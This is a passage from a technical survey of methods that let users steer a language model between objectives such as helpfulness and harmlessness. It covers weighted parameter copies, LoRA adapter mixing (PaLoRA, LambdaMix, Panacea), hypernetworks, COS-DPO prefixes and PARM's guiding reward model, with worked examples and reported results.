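because S(w) contains that copy multiplied by wᵢ. (With an adjustable KL penalty, there is a further factor of 1 − β.) At w = (0.8, 0.2), with harmlessness first, the gradient for the harmlessness copy is four times as large as the gradient for the helpfulness copy. At (1, 0), the helpfulness copy doesn't change at all. Wang and colleagues trained with Adafactor, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, so the actual steps follow these proportions only roughly.

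The two copies' gradients always point in the same direction, so a single step cannot push the copies in opposite directions. They diverge over many steps. When harmlessness has most of the weight, cautious responses earn a higher reward and the harmlessness copy receives most of the update. When helpfulness has most of the weight, full answers earn a higher reward and the other copy receives most of the update. Only this link between the reward and the size of each copy's update ties a copy to its objective.

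Rewarded Soups can be seen as full CLP trained only at the corners of the weight simplex. At the corner (1, 0), only the first copy generates responses, only the first reward scores them, and training updates only the first copy. CLP also trains at all the points between the corners.

Wang and colleagues give a small example in which this makes the difference. A model has one prompt and three possible responses:

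| Response | Reward on objective 1 | Reward on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When the weight on the first objective is between 0.25 and 0.75, C has the highest weighted reward. But a specialist for the first objective learns to always give A, and a specialist for the second learns to always give B. Neither learns to produce C, and a mixture of their logits can't produce it either. When Wang and colleagues ran the example, CLP found C but Rewarded Soups did not. CLP generates responses at intermediate weights during training, so it sometimes samples C at those weights and receives a high reward.

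The result that the logits of perfect specialists average exactly doesn't apply to this example, because the example has no KL penalty. With a penalty, a perfect specialist for the first objective would still give C a small probability, though a larger one than it gives B. The average of two such specialists would favour C at even weights. Real specialists are only approximately right, and their errors matter most for responses that they hardly ever generate. Wang and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting loss. The bound grows as the specialists' behaviours overlap less, and becomes infinite when they don't overlap.

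### One adapter per objective

LoRA adapters can take the place of the copies. With one adapter BᵢAᵢ per objective, each adapted matrix becomes

W(w) = W₀ + c · (w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + … + wₘBₘAₘ)

where c is a fixed constant that sets the overall strength of the adapters.

A 2×2 example shows how the parameters change. Let W₀ have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let c = 1. The harmlessness adapter consists of the column B₁ = (1, 2) and the row A₁ = (1, 0), whose product has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). The helpfulness adapter consists of the column B₂ = (2, −1) and the row A₂ = (0, 1), whose product has rows (0, 2) and (0, −1). The table lists each matrix's upper row, then its lower row.

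| | w = (0.8, 0.2) | w = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness part, w₁B₁A₁ | (0.8, 0), (1.6, 0) | (0.2, 0), (0.4, 0) |
| Helpfulness part, w₂B₂A₂ | (0, 0.4), (0, −0.2) | (0, 1.6), (0, −0.8) |
| Adapted matrix, W(w) | (2.8, 1.4), (1.6, 2.8) | (2.2, 2.6), (0.4, 2.2) |
| Output for the input (1, 1) | (4.2, 4.4) | (4.8, 2.6) |

At w = (0.5, 0.5) the output is (4.5, 3.5), halfway between the two. The output of a single matrix therefore changes evenly with the weights, but the output of a whole language model generally does not.

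Since the weights add up to 1, anything that the adapters have in common stays at full strength whatever the user asks for. With two objectives, the formula is the same as

W(w) = W₀ + c · B₂A₂ + c · w₁ · (B₁A₁ − B₂A₂)

and only the difference between the adapters responds to the weights. In the example, moving from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2) adds 0.6 times that difference.

### PaLoRA: adapters for several tasks

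*Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* (Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret, 2024) introduced this design as PaLoRA. Most of its networks performed several tasks on the same image, such as labelling every pixel of a street scene and estimating how far away each one is, and none were language models. PaLoRA uses the same preference weights to mix the adapters and to weight each task's error in the total, which ties each adapter to its task.

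When PaLoRA trains a network from scratch, it trains W₀ along with the adapters, so W₀ can learn what the tasks have in common. On the street scenes, the adapters added 4.2% more parameters. An earlier method that keeps a complete copy of the network for each task added 100% and did slightly worse on all four measures. PaLoRA can also start from a trained network and train only the adapters, which took 5% of the original training time on the street scenes.

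Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether the adapters had specialised by trying weights outside the simplex on images with two handwritten digits to identify. With weights of (−1, 1), which subtract the first adapter, the network got much worse at the first task and less so at the second. With weights of (0, 0), which remove both adapters, it could not distinguish the digits well, so the shared part of the network was not enough alone.

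PaLoRA also replaces random preference weights with a fixed schedule. Each batch uses several sets of weights, evenly spaced over the simplex, and a formula draws them towards the centre early in training:

wᵢ(τ) = aᵢ^(τ/Q) / ( a₁^(τ/Q) + … + aₘ^(τ/Q) )

Here a is one of the evenly spaced sets, τ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, and Q controls the speed. If a = (0.8, 0.2), the weights are (0.5, 0.5) when the exponent is 0, (0.67, 0.33) when it is 0.5, (0.8, 0.2) when it is 1, and (0.94, 0.06) when it is 2, so the network learns general features first and specialises later. In a search over many settings, random weights sometimes reached a high hypervolume but often left some results dominated by others. The fixed schedule gave well-distributed fronts more reliably.

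### LambdaMix: the same adapters with reinforcement learning

In November 2026, Karouzos and Aletras applied PaLoRA's adapters to language models. LambdaMix freezes the original model and trains one rank-8 adapter per objective.

The training algorithm is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. PPO needs an estimate of how much reward to expect for a prompt. GRPO instead generates several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. One update of LambdaMix works like this:

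1. Take the next set of preference weights from the schedule, and mix the adapters with it.
2. Generate eight responses to each prompt with the mixed model, and score every response on every objective.
3. For each objective separately, subtract the average score of the eight responses and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Combine the standardised scores with the same preference weights.
5. Standardise the combined scores across the whole batch, and update the adapters to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a KL penalty.

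As a formula, the third and fourth steps give response j the score

Uⱼ = w₁ · (r₁ⱼ − mean₁) / sd₁ + … + wₘ · (rₘⱼ − meanₘ) / sdₘ

where r₁ⱼ is its reward on the first objective, and mean₁ and sd₁ are the average and standard deviation of that reward over the eight responses.

Standardising puts the rewards on a common scale, but it also changes their relative influence from prompt to prompt, because the standard deviation varies. Suppose one objective is to solve a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four of the eight answers are correct, the standardised scores are 0.94 and −0.94, a gap of 1.87. If seven are correct, they are 0.35 and −2.47, a gap of 2.83. A mistake is therefore penalised more on the easier problem, relative to a lapse on the other objective. The preference weights no longer set a fixed exchange rate between the original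 rewards. Karouzos and Aletras suggest this may be why standardisation reduced the hypervolume for some of their models.

The schedule follows PaLoRA's formula, but it cycles through only four target weights: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5), and one random draw that stays the same throughout training. The weights for all four targets start at (0.5, 0.5). By update 15 of 500, the weights moving toward (1, 0) have reached about (0.86, 0.14), and by update 50 they are almost at (1, 0). Most of the training therefore uses weights at or near (1, 0), (0, 1), and (0.5, 0.5).

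The preference weights have two jobs in this procedure: they mix the adapters and they combine the rewards. Karouzos and Aletras tested on Qwen3.5-9B what happens when the weights do only one of these jobs during training and stay at (0.5, 0.5) for the other. Afterwards they varied the adapter mixture in every version and measured the span:

| Weights vary during training in | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
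|---|---|---|
| Both the mixture and the rewards | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| The mixture only | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| The rewards only | 0.14 | 0.17 |

CLP's gradient rule helps explain why both jobs are necessary. If the mixture stays at (0.5, 0.5), the two adapters receive equal shares of the same gradient at every step. They differ only in their random starting values, so training does little to make them specialise. If the rewards stay at equal weights, every mixture trains towards the same balance, so training gives the model no incentive to behave differently from one mixture to the next.

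### Panacea: preference weights as singular values

Zhong and colleagues wanted the preference weights to control as few numbers as possible. A rank-8 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters contains nearly 20 million numbers, and they expected that producing a separate set for each preference would make training difficult and unstable. Their method, Panacea, uses the preference weights to change only the strengths of a few components in each matrix.

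It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the columns of V. The matrix Σ is zero except on its diagonal. Each diagonal entry, or singular value, sets the strength of one pair of columns. SVD-LoRA learns its correction to the frozen matrix in this form:

W = W₀ + UΣVᵀ

A penalty during training keeps the columns close to right angles. With m objectives, Panacea gives Σ the diagonal entries

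σ₁, σ₂, …, σₖ, s·w₁, s·w₂, …, s·wₘ

The k shared values σ are ordinary trained parameters and stay the same for every user. The last m entries are the preference weights, multiplied by a scale s that training learns separately for each matrix. Written out as a sum, the adapted matrix is

W(w) = W₀ + (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ) + s · (w₁uₖ₊₁vₖ₊₁ᵀ + … + wₘuₖ₊ₘvₖ₊ₘᵀ)

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th columns of U and V. Panacea thus combines one shared adapter of rank k with a rank-1 adapter for each objective. Zhong and colleagues always set k to 8, so with two objectives a matrix has ten strengths, of which two depend on the user. Two out of ten may sound too few to matter, but in their preliminary tests an adapter with a total rank of only 4 did about as well as training all the parameters.

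The scale s is necessary because the preference weights and the shared values differ so much in size. The shared values usually ended up between 0.01 and 0.00001, while a typical preference weight is 0.5. Without scaling, the preference part would be between 50 and 50,000 times as strong as the shared part. The size of the shared values also varies from matrix to matrix, so no single scale suits the whole model. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the learned scales with fixed ones between 1 and 0.00001, all the fronts were much worse.

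### A training step in Panacea

The shared values and the scales all start at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Draw preference weights from the simplex, choosing the corners more often than other points so that each objective's own columns learn to serve it.
2. Write the weights into the diagonal of every adapted matrix.
3. Measure how well the resulting model does on each objective, and combine the results into one number using the same weights.
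4. Update U, V, the shared values and the scales to increase that number. The preference weights themselves are inputs and do not change.

For the third part, Panacea can use the weighted reward or the Tchebycheff objective. The Tchebycheff objective needs an ideal score zᵢ for each objective, at least as high as any score the model can reach. It considers how far a response falls short of each ideal, multiplies the shortfalls by the weights, and counts only the largest:

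score = −max( w₁(z₁ − r₁), …, wₘ(zₘ − rₘ) )

Recall the full answer that scores 2 for harmlessness and 9 for helpfulness, and the refusal that scores 9 and 1. Add a partial answer that scores 5 and 5, and let both ideals be 10. With equal weights, the two objectives rank the responses differently:

| Response | Weighted reward | Weighted shortfalls | Tchebycheff score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer (2, 9) | 5.5 | 4 and 0.5 | −4 |
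| Refusal (9, 1) | 5 | 0.5 and 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Partial answer (5, 5) | 5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | −2.5 |

The Tchebycheff objective favours the partial answer because that answer avoids a large shortfall on either side. No choice of weights makes the weighted reward favour it, since either the full answer or the refusal always scores more than 5.

Zhong and colleagues found the Tchebycheff objective less suitable for reinforcement learning because the highest possible reward from a reward model is hard to know in practice. It fits DPO and supervised fine-tuning better, where Panacea applies it to the training objectives themselves, whose ideal value is known to be 0.

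### The theorem on the whole Pareto front

Zhong and colleagues proved that Panacea, when training reaches the optimum, recovers the entire Pareto front for almost every set of preference weights. The theorem covers both the weighted sum and the Tchebycheff objective, and it has two assumptions:

- For every set of preference weights, the model can reach the highest possible value of the combined objective.
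- For any given set of weights, the models that Panacea can represent include every possible probability distribution over responses.

For the weighted sum, the proof must show that results like the partial answer, which the weighted reward never selects, cannot lie on the front. Otherwise, training on the weighted reward would miss them. The second assumption, that the model can represent every distribution, rules this out. Such a model can give the full answer half the time and refuse otherwise. Its average scores are then 5.5 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, which dominate the partial answer's 5 and 5. By changing the probabilities, the model can reach any point on the straight line between two achievable results, so the front never curves inward. Every point on such a front has the highest weighted sum for some set of weights.

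The rest follows from the first assumption. Training maximises the combined objective averaged over all preference weights. If the model fell short of the best value over any sizeable range of weights, the average could still rise, so training would not have reached the optimum. For the Tchebycheff objective, the proof needs no coin tosses because, by an older theorem, a result is on the Pareto front exactly when it is the best for some set of weights.

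Zhong and colleagues consider both assumptions easy to satisfy, although the second is a strong requirement for an adapter with a rank of about ten. The coin toss also shows that the theorem guarantees little for an individual user. Someone who asks for an even balance probably wants a careful answer every time, and would be poorly served by a model that sometimes answers recklessly and sometimes refuses, even though that model has better average scores.

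### Panacea's experiments

The 2024 experiments used two to ten objectives. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Zhong and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 with only basic instruction training, because models with extensive safety training were hard to steer towards answering risky requests. A third objective, conciseness, rewarded shorter answers. The tests with up to ten objectives used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and objectives such as being humorous, philosophical, sycophantic or formal.

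The main baseline was Rewarded Soups. The table gives hypervolumes for the weighted-sum version of Panacea. The scales differ between rows, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

| Objectives | Model and training | Rewarded Soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1, RLHF | 517 | 915 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2, RLHF | 519 | 840 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
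| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2, RLHF | 13,519 | 17,097 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2, DPO | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| 3 qualities | Llama 3, supervised | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4 qualities | Llama 3, supervised | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 5 qualities | Llama 3, supervised | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 10 qualities | Llama 3, supervised | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Panacea with the weighted sum did better than the other methods in every comparison in the table, by a wide margin with RLHF and a narrow one with DPO. The Tchebycheff version did slightly worse than the weighted sum in both tests that included it, and on Llama 1 its hypervolume of 0.317 was just below that of Rewarded Soups. In the RLHF test on Llama 1, Zhong and colleagues also trained eleven specialist models, one for each set of weights in the test. Panacea's single model produced a better front than the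 specialist models did. Zhong and colleagues suggest that what it learned for one set of weights also helped with the others.

The Panacea paper's implementation of its baseline, Rewarded Soups, may have exaggerated Panacea's advantage. Each specialist has its own U, Σ and V, and the implementation averages each factor across the specialists before multiplying the three averages. With two specialists at equal weights, the product contains each one's own correction at one eighth of its strength, instead of one half. The remaining six terms combine factors from different specialists, which may not fit together. This doesn't affect settings that put all the weight on one preference, only those in between, where Panacea's lead was largest.

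With ten objectives, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12 against 0.01, or twelve times as large. Differences in volume grow quickly with the number of dimensions, however, and a ten-dimensional box has twelve times the volume of another if each of its sides is only 28% longer. By the same calculation, Panacea's advantage per objective was about 20% with three objectives, 28% with four and 33% with five. Its lead per objective therefore held up as objectives were added, but it did not grow tenfold.

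These tests with Llama 3 were also easier than the ones on helpfulness and harmlessness. Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself wrote the training examples when asked to respond humorously, formally and so on. The scores measured how well the trained model predicted such text, and no reward model or person judged the responses it generated. The experiment shows that ten preference weights can steer one model between ten styles that it could already produce.

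Zhong and colleagues also tried adapting only parts of the network. Adapting only the attention layers, only the non-attention layers, or only the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting the whole network, but adapting only the last ten was clearly worse. CLP's final-layer variant was weak too, so in both methods the preference weights need to take effect before the model has done most of its processing.

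## How do hypernetworks turn preference weights into changes in the model?

Conditional Language Policy, LambdaMix and Panacea fix the rule that turns preference weights into parameters before training starts. With a hypernetwork, training finds the rule as well. A hypernetwork is a small network whose output serves as the parameters of another network, called the target network, or modifies them. If h is the hypernetwork and φ stands for its own parameters, the target network's parameters are

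θ(w) = h(w; φ)

David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le introduced hypernetworks in 2016, for purposes other than preferences.

### Pareto hypernetworks

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, used one to produce a network for any set of preference weights. Their hypernetwork passes the weights through two hidden layers of up to 100 units each. A separate linear output layer then produces each block of the target network's parameters. A training step works as follows:

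1. Draw preference weights from a Dirichlet distribution. Navon and colleagues used a concentration of 0.2, which strongly favours extreme weights.
2. Feed the weights to the hypernetwork, which outputs a complete set of parameters for the target network.
3. Run the target network on a batch of data, and measure its error on each objective.
4. Add up the errors, each multiplied by its preference weight, and update φ to reduce the total.

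The target network has no trainable parameters of its own, so everything it learns is stored in φ.

A second version changes the last step to target errors that satisfy w₁ · error₁ = w₂ · error₂. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), the error on the first objective should be a quarter of the error on the second. Like the Tchebycheff objective, this version can reach trade-offs that a weighted sum misses.

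None of the experiments used language models. On images containing two handwritten digits, the weighted-sum version reached a hypervolume of 2.90 after 12 minutes of training, while five specialists reached 2.85 after 45 minutes. A hypernetwork can produce networks for any number of settings, and extra settings can only raise the hypervolume. But in many cases it also beat the specialists at the exact weights they were trained for, which Navon and colleagues attribute to the parameters that all settings share.

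### Why not generate a whole language model?

The output layers make a hypernetwork much larger than its target. If the last hidden layer has d units, the output layers have d weights for each parameter of the target. In *A Two-Phase Adaptive Balanced Penalty Method for Controllable Pareto Front Learning* (2026), a hypernetwork with about 8.66 million parameters generates a network with only 31,910, about 270 times fewer. With 100 units in that layer, a hypernetwork for a language model of 7 billion parameters would need about 700 billion parameters.

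Chunking makes the hypernetwork smaller by generating the target network in pieces and using the same output layer for many of them. A learned descriptor specifies which piece to produce. Navon and colleagues generated an image network of 11.4 million parameters this way, with about a fiftieth of the trainable parameters that five specialists needed. But a chunked hypernetwork for a language model would still have to output billions of parameters for each new preference. Those parameters would have to reproduce everything the model learned in pretraining, even though a change of preference needs only a small correction to it.

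Generating a complete network is still practical when the network is small, as in *MO-Playground* (2026), which does this for robot control. For language models, researchers usually generate LoRA adapters, often from a text description of the task, as *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. The hypernetwork in *Zhyper* (2025) generates even less, only a compact signal that adjusts an adapter from inside. The method performed about as well as earlier ones with roughly a tenth of the parameters.

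### HyperDPO: a mask on learned embeddings

In *HyperDPO*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) keep the language model's parameters the same for every preference and generate part of the model's input. In a later version, they renamed the method *COS-DPO* and presented it as an alternative to hypernetworks. The original name also fits, because small networks still turn the preference weights into modifiers of learned numbers.

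Before a language model processes a prompt, it replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers. COS-DPO places eight extra embeddings, called virtual tokens, in front of the prompt. They correspond to no words, and training sets their values directly. The preference weights change them in three steps:

1. Two small networks convert w into two thin matrices, F(w) and G(w).
2. The product of these matrices forms a mask with one entry for every number in the virtual tokens.
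3. The mask multiplies the virtual tokens entry by entry, and the result goes in front of the prompt's embeddings.

If P contains the learned virtual tokens and ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, the prefix is

P(w) = P ⊙ ( F(w) G(w) )

For example, take two virtual tokens with three numbers each, (2, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 2). Suppose that at w = (0.8, 0.2) the first network outputs the column (1, 2) and the second outputs the row (0.5, 1, 0). The mask then has rows (0.5, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and the virtual tokens become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 6, 0). A small change in the weights produces a small change in the mask, and therefore in the prefix. Digits in a text prompt don't have this property, because the model receives them as separate tokens.

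Training updates the virtual tokens, the two small networks and a LoRA adapter on the language model. The adapter is the same for all preferences. The loss is a weighted sum of DPO losses, averaged over weights from a Dirichlet distribution:

loss = w₁ · DPO₁ + w₂ · DPO₂ + … + wₘ · DPOₘ

Each DPO loss uses its own labels for the same fixed pairs of responses. Suppose the labels favour response A for harmlessness and response B for helpfulness. Let p be the probability, as DPO calculates it, that A is the better response. The loss for this pair is

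−w₁ log p − w₂ log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = w₁. With 80% of the weight on harmlessness, training therefore moves p towards 0.8, and with 60% towards 0.6. In MO-ODPO, A would simply win in both cases. As in MO-ODPO, though, a pair is no use for learning the trade-off if the same response wins on both objectives.

Ren and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. Their dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, has 83,400 entries, each with a prompt and two responses labelled for helpfulness and for harmlessness. They used two baselines, a set of eleven specialists and a DPO version of Rewarded Soups, and gave both eight virtual tokens as well.

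| Method | Hypervolume, GPT-2 | Hypervolume, Alpaca 7B | Training time, Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven specialists | 0.1767 | 0.1687 | 26.2 hours |
| Rewarded Soups with DPO | 0.1840 | 0.1427 | 4.8 hours |
| COS-DPO | 0.1942 | 0.1689 | 2.4 hours |

On the larger model, COS-DPO did no better than the specialists but took much less time to train. These hypervolumes are calculated from DPO losses on test pairs, which measure how well the model distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. Nobody scored the answers the model would write at different weights.

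COS-DPO also offers a second control, over how far the model departs from its starting point. Ren and colleagues proved that if s is the optimal model's score for a response, and s₀ is the starting model's score, then

(1 − 1/c) · s₀ + (1/c) · s

is optimal for a KL penalty c times as strong. With c = 2, this is the average of the two scores. A developer can therefore adjust the penalty without training again, although every response then requires running both models. Ren and colleagues demonstrated this on a model that ranks web pages, not on a language model.

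### Factors computed from a user's choices

Many people could not say whether they want 60% or 70% of the weight on helpfulness. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, instead ask a user to choose between pairs of responses, and compute the changes to the model from those choices. Their method builds on neural processes, a family of models that learn to make predictions from a handful of observations. If D stands for the user's choices, the general formula is

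θ(D) = θ ⊙ τ(D)

where τ(D) contains the multiplying factors. A separate factor for every parameter would bring back the size problem, so the actual method uses far fewer:

1. Another language model, Llama-3-8B, converts each response in the user's choices into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder network combines all the choices into one list of 256 numbers, z. It accepts any number of choices.
3. For every attention layer, two linear maps turn z into a factor γ and a shift δ for each number in the layer's output.
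4. The layer's output o then becomes γ(z) ⊙ o + δ(z).

The last step changes the layer's output, but it is equivalent to changing the layer's parameters. Xie, Ban and colleagues show this in *UniARM* (2026) for a similar design. For example, a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3). Scaling this output by factors of 1.5 and 0.5 gives (4.5, 1.5). Multiplying the matrix's first row by 1.5 and its second by 0.5 gives the same result. The shift adds a constant to the output.

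Kobalczyk and colleagues trained the encoder, the linear maps and a LoRA adapter on Gemma-2B, a small open model. Each training step selects one user and draws up to six of that user's choices for the encoder. The DPO loss then measures how well the adapted model predicts other choices by the same user. The data doesn't need to record which objective each user cares about.

Half of the simulated users always chose the more helpful response and half the more honest one, and the test included only pairs on which the two groups disagreed. Ordinary DPO averaged 50% accuracy, as any fixed ranking must, because each response was right for half of the users. The conditioned model became more accurate for both groups as it received more choices. After ten choices, a reward model built the same way performed nearly as well as separate reward models for each group. In a simpler test with artificial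 data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 75.2% with no choices to 88.2% with three and 97.2% with ten.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also simulated users who weighted helpfulness and honesty in different proportions. The reward model's accuracy improved across the whole range, but they did not repeat this test with the language model. The language model's ability to balance two objectives evenly is therefore less certain than its ability to switch from one to the other.

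The method also depends on which pairs the user sees. If one response is both more helpful and more honest, both kinds of user choose it, and the choice reveals nothing. Kobalczyk and colleagues calculated how often the best possible guess about a user's type, based on a single choice, would be wrong:

error rate = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores, which are assumed to be normally distributed. The error rate is 0 when ρ is −1, because every pair then forces a choice between the objectives. It is 25% when the scores are unrelated, 37% when ρ is 0.7, and 50%, no better than chance, when ρ is 1. Helpful responses are often honest too, so a system based on this method would learn little about a user from randomly chosen pairs. It would do better to pick pairs on which the objectives conflict.

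### PARM: a bilinear adapter on a guiding model

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, don't train the language model that answers the user. They adapt a second model, which can be smaller, and use it to guide the first one token by token. This second model is an autoregressive reward model, meaning that it scores every possible next token instead of a finished response. The probability of the next token is proportional to

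π_base(token) · π_θ(w)(token)^(1/β)

where π_base is the frozen language model, π_θ(w) is the reward model, and β sets how strongly the reward model guides it. Suppose the frozen model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4 as the first word of a reply, and β is 1. If the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8 when harmlessness has most of the weight, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the reply begins with "Sorry" 73% of the time. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.3 when helpfulness has most of the weight, "Sure" comes first 78% of the time.

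Only the reward model receives the preference weights. They enter through a bilinear adapter, which places a small square matrix between the two thin matrices of LoRA:

θ(w) = θ₀ + s · ( B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(w)A₂ )

The first product is the same for every user and the second depends on w. The constant s sets the adapter's overall strength. In the experiments, both middle matrices were 4×4, so the preference weights determined 16 numbers for each adapted matrix.

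Each row of A₂ picks out one feature of the input, and each column of B₂ is one direction in which the output can change. Each entry of W₂ sets how strongly one feature moves the output in one direction. Panacea's adapter is the special case in which the middle matrices are diagonal and W₂ contains the scaled preference weights. Each feature can then move the output only in its own direction, whereas a full 4×4 matrix allows all 16 pairings of feature and direction.

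Lin and colleagues prove that the bilinear form covers more dimensions than LoRA, but only when A and B are fixed. For a single preference, multiplying W and A in advance gives an ordinary LoRA adapter. The advantage is that different preferences can combine the same features and directions in different ways.

The hypernetwork that produces W₂(w) is a single linear layer. Since the preference weights add up to 1, its output can always be written as

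W₂(w) = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₘMₘ

with one learned 4×4 matrix per objective. PARM therefore follows the same multiply-and-add rule as LambdaMix, applied to much smaller matrices.

In each training step, PARM draws preference weights, computes θ(w), and takes a batch of labelled pairs for each objective. The loss for each objective is the DPO loss without the comparison to a starting model. Training updates the thin matrices, W₁ and the linear layer to minimise the sum of these losses, each multiplied by its preference weight.

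Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 8,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and used it to guide a frozen Alpaca model of the same size. They tested eleven settings and scored the responses with two existing reward models. Their main comparison was with GenARM, which trains a separate token-level reward model for each objective and combines the scores. They also tested a version of PARM that replaced their own adapter with Panacea's, at a similar size.

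| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM with Panacea's adapter | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |

Compared with Panacea's adapter, the full middle matrix raised the hypervolume by 11% and the average weighted reward by 60%. The shared part of the adapter also helped. When it was removed and the preference part was given the whole rank, the hypervolume fell to 104.42.

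The same reward model also guided a frozen model with 65 billion parameters, where PARM scored 121.73 and GenARM 114.76. In a test with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, a reward model with 1.1 billion parameters guided Llama-2-7B-Chat. PARM's hypervolume was 82.12, compared with 44.38 for GenARM.

UniARM, from February 2026, keeps PARM's frozen language model but replaces the preference part of the adapter with factors and shifts, as in Kobalczyk and colleagues' method. It embeds a written description of each objective, mixes the embeddings in proportion to w, and computes the factors and shifts from the mixture. Xie and colleagues repeated the test with Alpaca and measured a hypervolume of 129.16 for UniARM and 108.95 for PARM, with adapters of the same size. More than a quarter of the gain came from an additional loss that uses labels based on the weighted reward, without which UniARM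 reached 123.53.

### From text to generated parameters

The table arranges the methods by where the preference enters, from text in the prompt to a fully generated network.

| Where the preference enters | What changes with the preference | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Words and digits | Rewards-in-Context, Directional Preference Alignment, MO-ODPO, MOC, MAESTRO |
| Learned embeddings before the prompt | A mask on eight virtual tokens | COS-DPO |
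| Outputs of layers | A factor and a shift for each number | Kobalczyk and colleagues' method, UniARM |
| The inside of an adapter | Two to ten strengths in Panacea, a 4×4 matrix in PARM | Panacea, PARM |
| Whole adapters or copies | The proportions in which they are mixed | LambdaMix, Conditional Language Policy |
| All parameters | The complete network | Pareto hypernetworks |

Karouzos and Aletras point out that a model with preferences in its prompt has to learn how the text should change its response, whereas LambdaMix changes the adapter directly. COS-DPO doesn't use digits, but the language model still has to learn what the prefix means. In the methods from the third row down, the preference changes the calculation itself at every token.

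A method further down the table can generate fewer numbers than one above it. In a model with 32 layers and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, PARM adapts three matrices per layer, so its hypernetwork outputs 1,536 numbers, while the mask in COS-DPO has 32,768 entries. How the preference weights can change the model also depends on whether the rule that computes these numbers from the weights is linear, as in PARM, or non-linear, as in COS-DPO.

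## Which route can express more trade-offs?

Panacea, LambdaMix, PARM and Conditional Language Policy (CLP) compute their parameters from the preference weights with a linear rule, which limits how each matrix can change with the preferences. Prompts and non-linear hypernetworks don't have this limit. But a language model's many layers can together turn a simple change in the parameters into a complicated change in behaviour. A model may also fail to learn trade-offs that it could represent.

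### A straight line through the parameters

With two objectives, the second weight is 1 − w₁, so CLP's formula becomes

S(w) = w₁S₁ + (1 − w₁)S₂ = S₂ + w₁ · (S₁ − S₂)

As w₁ goes from 0 to 1, the parameters move in a straight line from S₂ to S₁, and equal steps in the weights move them equal distances. The same rearrangement, already given for LambdaMix, works for Panacea. Let u₁ and v₁ be the columns that belong to the first objective, and u₂ and v₂ those of the second. Then

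W(w) = C + w₁ · s · (u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ)

where C collects everything that stays the same for all users: the original matrix, the shared adapter and s · u₂v₂ᵀ. Wang and colleagues describe Panacea as an instance of CLP, and the formula shows why. It is CLP with copies that differ from one another only in a rank-1 part.

The methods do differ in the rank of the part that moves. The rank of a change to a matrix is the number of independent features of the input that the change responds to, and also the number of independent directions in which it can push the output. The rank of a difference is at most the sum of the two ranks, which gives these limits for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns:

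| Method | Part that moves with the weights | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| Panacea | Difference between two rank-1 matrices | 2 |
| PARM | A 4×4 matrix between two thin ones | 4 |
| LambdaMix | Difference between two rank-8 adapters | 16 |
| Full CLP | Difference between two complete matrices | 4,096 |

With m objectives, the line becomes a flat region with m − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three objectives. The limits rise to m for Panacea and 8m for LambdaMix.

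The path stays straight even at a high rank. If the best parameters for (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) do not lie on one line, even full CLP must compromise at one of the three settings or find other parameters that work equally well.

### From parameters to behaviour

A straight path in the parameters need not produce a straight path in behaviour. Suppose a model can give three replies to a risky question, with scores for harmlessness and then helpfulness:

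- "I can't help with that" scores 9 and 1.
- "I would start by…", which opens a full answer, scores 2 and 9.
- "Before you start…", which opens a careful answer, scores 7 and 7.

The model has to choose the first word before it writes the rest. The table shows the best weighted reward it can still reach after each first word.

| Preference weights | After "I" | After "Before" | Lead of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
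| (1, 0) | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5.5 | 7 | −1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 9 | 7 | +2 |

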